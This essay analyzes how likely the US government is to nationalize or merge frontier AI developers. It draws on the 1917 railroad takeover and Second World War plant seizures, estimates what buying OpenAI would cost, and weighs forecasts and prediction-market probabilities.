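| *AI 2027* | China starts nationalizing AI research in mid-2026 | China was steering its labs but had not formally taken them over, according to the Cairo Review |
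| Convergence Analysis | Officials add controls as security fears grow | They used a supply-chain-risk designation, an export order and a pre-release review in 2026 |
| *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* | The government remains a customer | The developers stayed separate, but Commerce took Fable off the market |

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked how Aschenbrenner's forecasts stood as of May 21, 2026. Most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not come true or had gone the other way. Export controls, for instance, had loosened. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines are still years away.

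The July break-in is a more interesting test of Aschenbrenner's forecast than the absence of a merger. It was close to the kind of event he described, and the government responded with a voluntary accord and a new task force. He could fairly say that the damage was too small to frighten officials into doing more, but he could say the same about any incident that didn't lead to a merger.

Convergence Analysis predicted the direction best, but its forecast was easier to meet, since almost any new restriction would confirm it. It also missed the reversals. Trump ended the reporting duty for large training runs in January 2025, and Commerce lifted its export order on Anthropic after 18 days. The same paper also made a harder prediction, that Washington would avoid slowing American research unless an agreement bound China too. This has held up fairly well. Officials delayed two releases in 2026,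 but they are not known to have ordered any developer to stop training.

### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The United States has previously consolidated a private industry without buying it. After the country entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads tried to coordinate voluntarily through a board of their executives. Laws against pooling traffic and revenue limited what the board could do. Federal agencies also issued so many priority orders for their own freight that the orders became meaningless. Loaded cars piled up near the Atlantic ports while other regions ran short of coal.

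President Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28, 1917, under a law passed by Congress sixteen months earlier that let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo then ran most of the country's lines as one system. He sent freight by the shortest route, regardless of who owned the track, and shared locomotives and terminals among companies that had been competitors.

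The shareholders kept their property. In March 1918, Congress promised each railroad an annual payment equal to its average operating income over the three years up to June 1917. These payments totaled roughly $900 million a year. The government had lost more than $1 billion by the time its control ended. McAdoo asked for a five-year extension after the war, and the rail unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920.

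The government's takeover of the railroads is a better precedent for AI consolidation than the Manhattan Project, because it took existing competitors and ran them together. But the government acted because trains had stopped moving and voluntary coordination had failed. A forecaster who expects the same for AI should name an equivalent breakdown. The most plausible one is a severe wartime shortage of computing power, because officials could then argue that five separate training efforts were wasting chips the military needed.

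### Plant seizures in the Second World War

Roosevelt seized dozens of plants and other businesses, mostly over labor disputes. In June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, he sent the Army to reopen a strikebound aircraft plant in California. His attorney general, Robert Jackson, defended that seizure. Eleven years later, Jackson joined the Supreme Court majority against Truman in the steel case. In April 1942 the Navy took over another aircraft maker, Brewster, because it was badly managed, and returned it about a month later under new managers.

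The legal basis became firmer as the war went on. A 1940 law let the president take over plants that refused compulsory military orders. In 1943 Congress passed another law over Roosevelt's veto, letting him seize plants where a labor dispute threatened war production. The 1943 law required the government to return a plant within 60 days of restoring normal output.

Officials stretched these powers. In 1944 they twice seized facilities of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer that had defied the War Labor Board, and soldiers carried its chairman out of his Chicago office. A district judge ruled that the law didn't cover a retailer, but an appeals court reversed him. The government returned the business before the Supreme Court could decide, which ended the case.

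Compensation could be tiny. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine for more than five months in 1943 to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court agreed that this was a taking, and the company got $2,241.26, the part of its losses that the government had caused.

These seizures kept production going and left each business separate. In the closest AI equivalent, a developer would cut off a model the military was using in a war, or its staff would refuse to maintain the model, and the government might take over that one company for a few months. The government would have little reason to merge the company with its competitors, and if it had several suppliers, it might switch to another instead.

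### What it would cost to buy one developer

If the government took a developer permanently, it would normally owe the owners fair market value. The table compares three sums with OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 and the valuation it was seeking in September.

| | OpenAI at $852 billion | OpenAI at $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| **Balance the DPA Fund can carry over each year ($750 million)** | 1,136 times as much | 1,867 times as much |
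| **DPA request for fiscal 2027 ($30.4 billion)** | 28 times as much | 46 times as much |
| **Planned 2026 investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta (about $725 billion)** | 1.2 times as much | 1.9 times as much |

Tom's Hardware published the $725 billion count after the companies' first-quarter results. The $750 million cap doesn't stop Congress from appropriating more, and the $30.4 billion is only a request. The DPA reform bill would raise the cap to $2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that would hardly change the comparison.

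Temporary control would cost less. A developer that had lost money for three years would receive nothing under the railroad formula, so a court would probably look for another measure, such as the rental value of the developer's computers. An annual award of 7% of an $852 billion valuation would cost the government about $60 billion a year, twice the DPA request.

The president couldn't buy a leading developer with the money he has now, but Congress could borrow enough, and it spent trillions on the pandemic in 2020. The government could also get a veto over important decisions for far less than the price of the whole company. The cost makes outright purchase unlikely but is weaker evidence against a joint venture in which private investors keep their shares.

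The running costs may be a bigger obstacle than the purchase price. A government project would have to keep buying chips and power as fast as the private companies do. The DPA request equals about 15 days of the four firms' planned investment. Unless Congress provided far more money, the project would depend on private capital, and the investors would want a say in how the government used their money.

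### Whether a crisis would change the law

Aschenbrenner's best evidence is March 2020, when much of the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Laws that look like firm limits in normal times can change quickly in an emergency. The railroad takeover also supports his forecast, because Congress settled the terms of federal control less than three months after Wilson took over the railroads.

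But Congress can spend money more easily than it can agree on who should run an industry. Wilson already had a law that let him act, and no comparable law exists for AI. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and describes this as an early sign of contingency planning. If Congress passed a standby power to take over developers in an emergency, the chance of consolidation would rise even before any president used it.

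Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so a takeover law would need their support as well as Trump's signature. Many of them want more government control over AI companies but might not want to give Trump that power. A large enough disaster could overcome that distrust. The kind of disaster also matters. A theft of model weights would most naturally lead to security rules, and a dangerous release to compulsory testing, neither of which requires the developers to merge.

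### Whether pressure is enough

The government has already changed what developers release without taking ownership of the companies. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic added safeguards to Fable before the Commerce Department lifted its order. A government that mainly wants to stop dangerous releases may therefore see little benefit in a takeover.

Government pressure has failed when a company cared enough to resist. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and investors didn't expect the refusal to ruin it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that a market on Anthropic's value when it goes public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the company was designated a supply-chain risk, then recovered within a day or two. Traders thought Anthropic had a good chance of winning in court, so the recovery reflected their confidence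 in the courts as much as the weakness of the threat.

Aschenbrenner could answer that delaying a product is easier than defending model weights against China or coordinating a pause. Still, a contract can require strict security, and in *AI 2027* the Pentagon uses one to demand clearances for OpenBrain's staff. A pause is harder because no company wants to stop alone. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that it should be possible to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced models worldwide. Developers could remain separate companies and agree on a joint pause under the DPA's protection for voluntary agreements, if officials could connect the pause to national defense.

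Government pressure is least likely to work when the goal is to make competing companies combine their chips and best researchers in one training effort. Their investors would lose the chance to win the race, and their staff could leave. Forced consolidation therefore makes the most sense to officials who believe the country needs that combined effort.

### Whether competition with China favors one project

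*AI 2027* gives the clearest argument for combining the American projects. In its scenario, OpenBrain has twice the computing power of China's leading developer in August 2027, and would have five times as much as that developer if it added its American competitors' data centers. That difference could decide the race if AI systems do most of the research and computing power limits how fast they can work. A single project would also have fewer sites to defend and fewer people who know its secrets.

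The same figures can also support an argument against a merger. In the story, American companies together hold 70% of the world's AI computing power and China holds 10%, so the United States is far ahead without a merger. Several teams can try different methods, and if one chooses badly, the others can continue. A single project could lose foreign-born researchers who can't get security clearances, and it would give China one obvious target to spy on or sabotage.

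In late 2024, the research group Forethought compared having one Western AI project with having several. It found the effects on security and on the race with China unclear, and tentatively preferred several because one project would concentrate too much power. This argument is about which option is better, but it also affects how likely consolidation is, because members of Congress who fear a president with sole control of superintelligence could refuse to fund a single project.

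The choice probably depends on the size of the lead. While American developers are comfortably ahead, merging them would risk a slowdown for little gain. If a Chinese developer caught up and more chips would clearly restore the lead, the case for pooling would be much stronger. Even *AI 2027* reserves the DPA plan for a situation in which the lead is in danger.

### Published probabilities

On October 3, 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus (2025) gave a 20% chance that the US government would "take control of any US AI company or project before 2029," based on 82 forecasters. That was before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the export order, so the forecast may be out of date.

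On June 7, 2026, Octagon AI, which analyzes prediction markets, showed a market price of 40% for government control "Before 2030". The price had moved between 34% and 43%. The market's deadline is a year later than the one on Metaculus, and its definition of control may differ, so the higher figure doesn't prove that forecasters changed their minds.

Another Metaculus page, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, gives a 75% chance of "soft nationalization" of any frontier company and a 40% chance of "hard nationalization". Only two people had made forecasts, so these figures are very weak evidence.

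None of these questions is about consolidation. If the government took over one developer and left the others competing, that would count as control but not as consolidation. Someone who accepts the 20% figure should therefore put the probability of a single national project by the end of 2028 below 20%, unless they think the government would take over a developer only to merge it with others.
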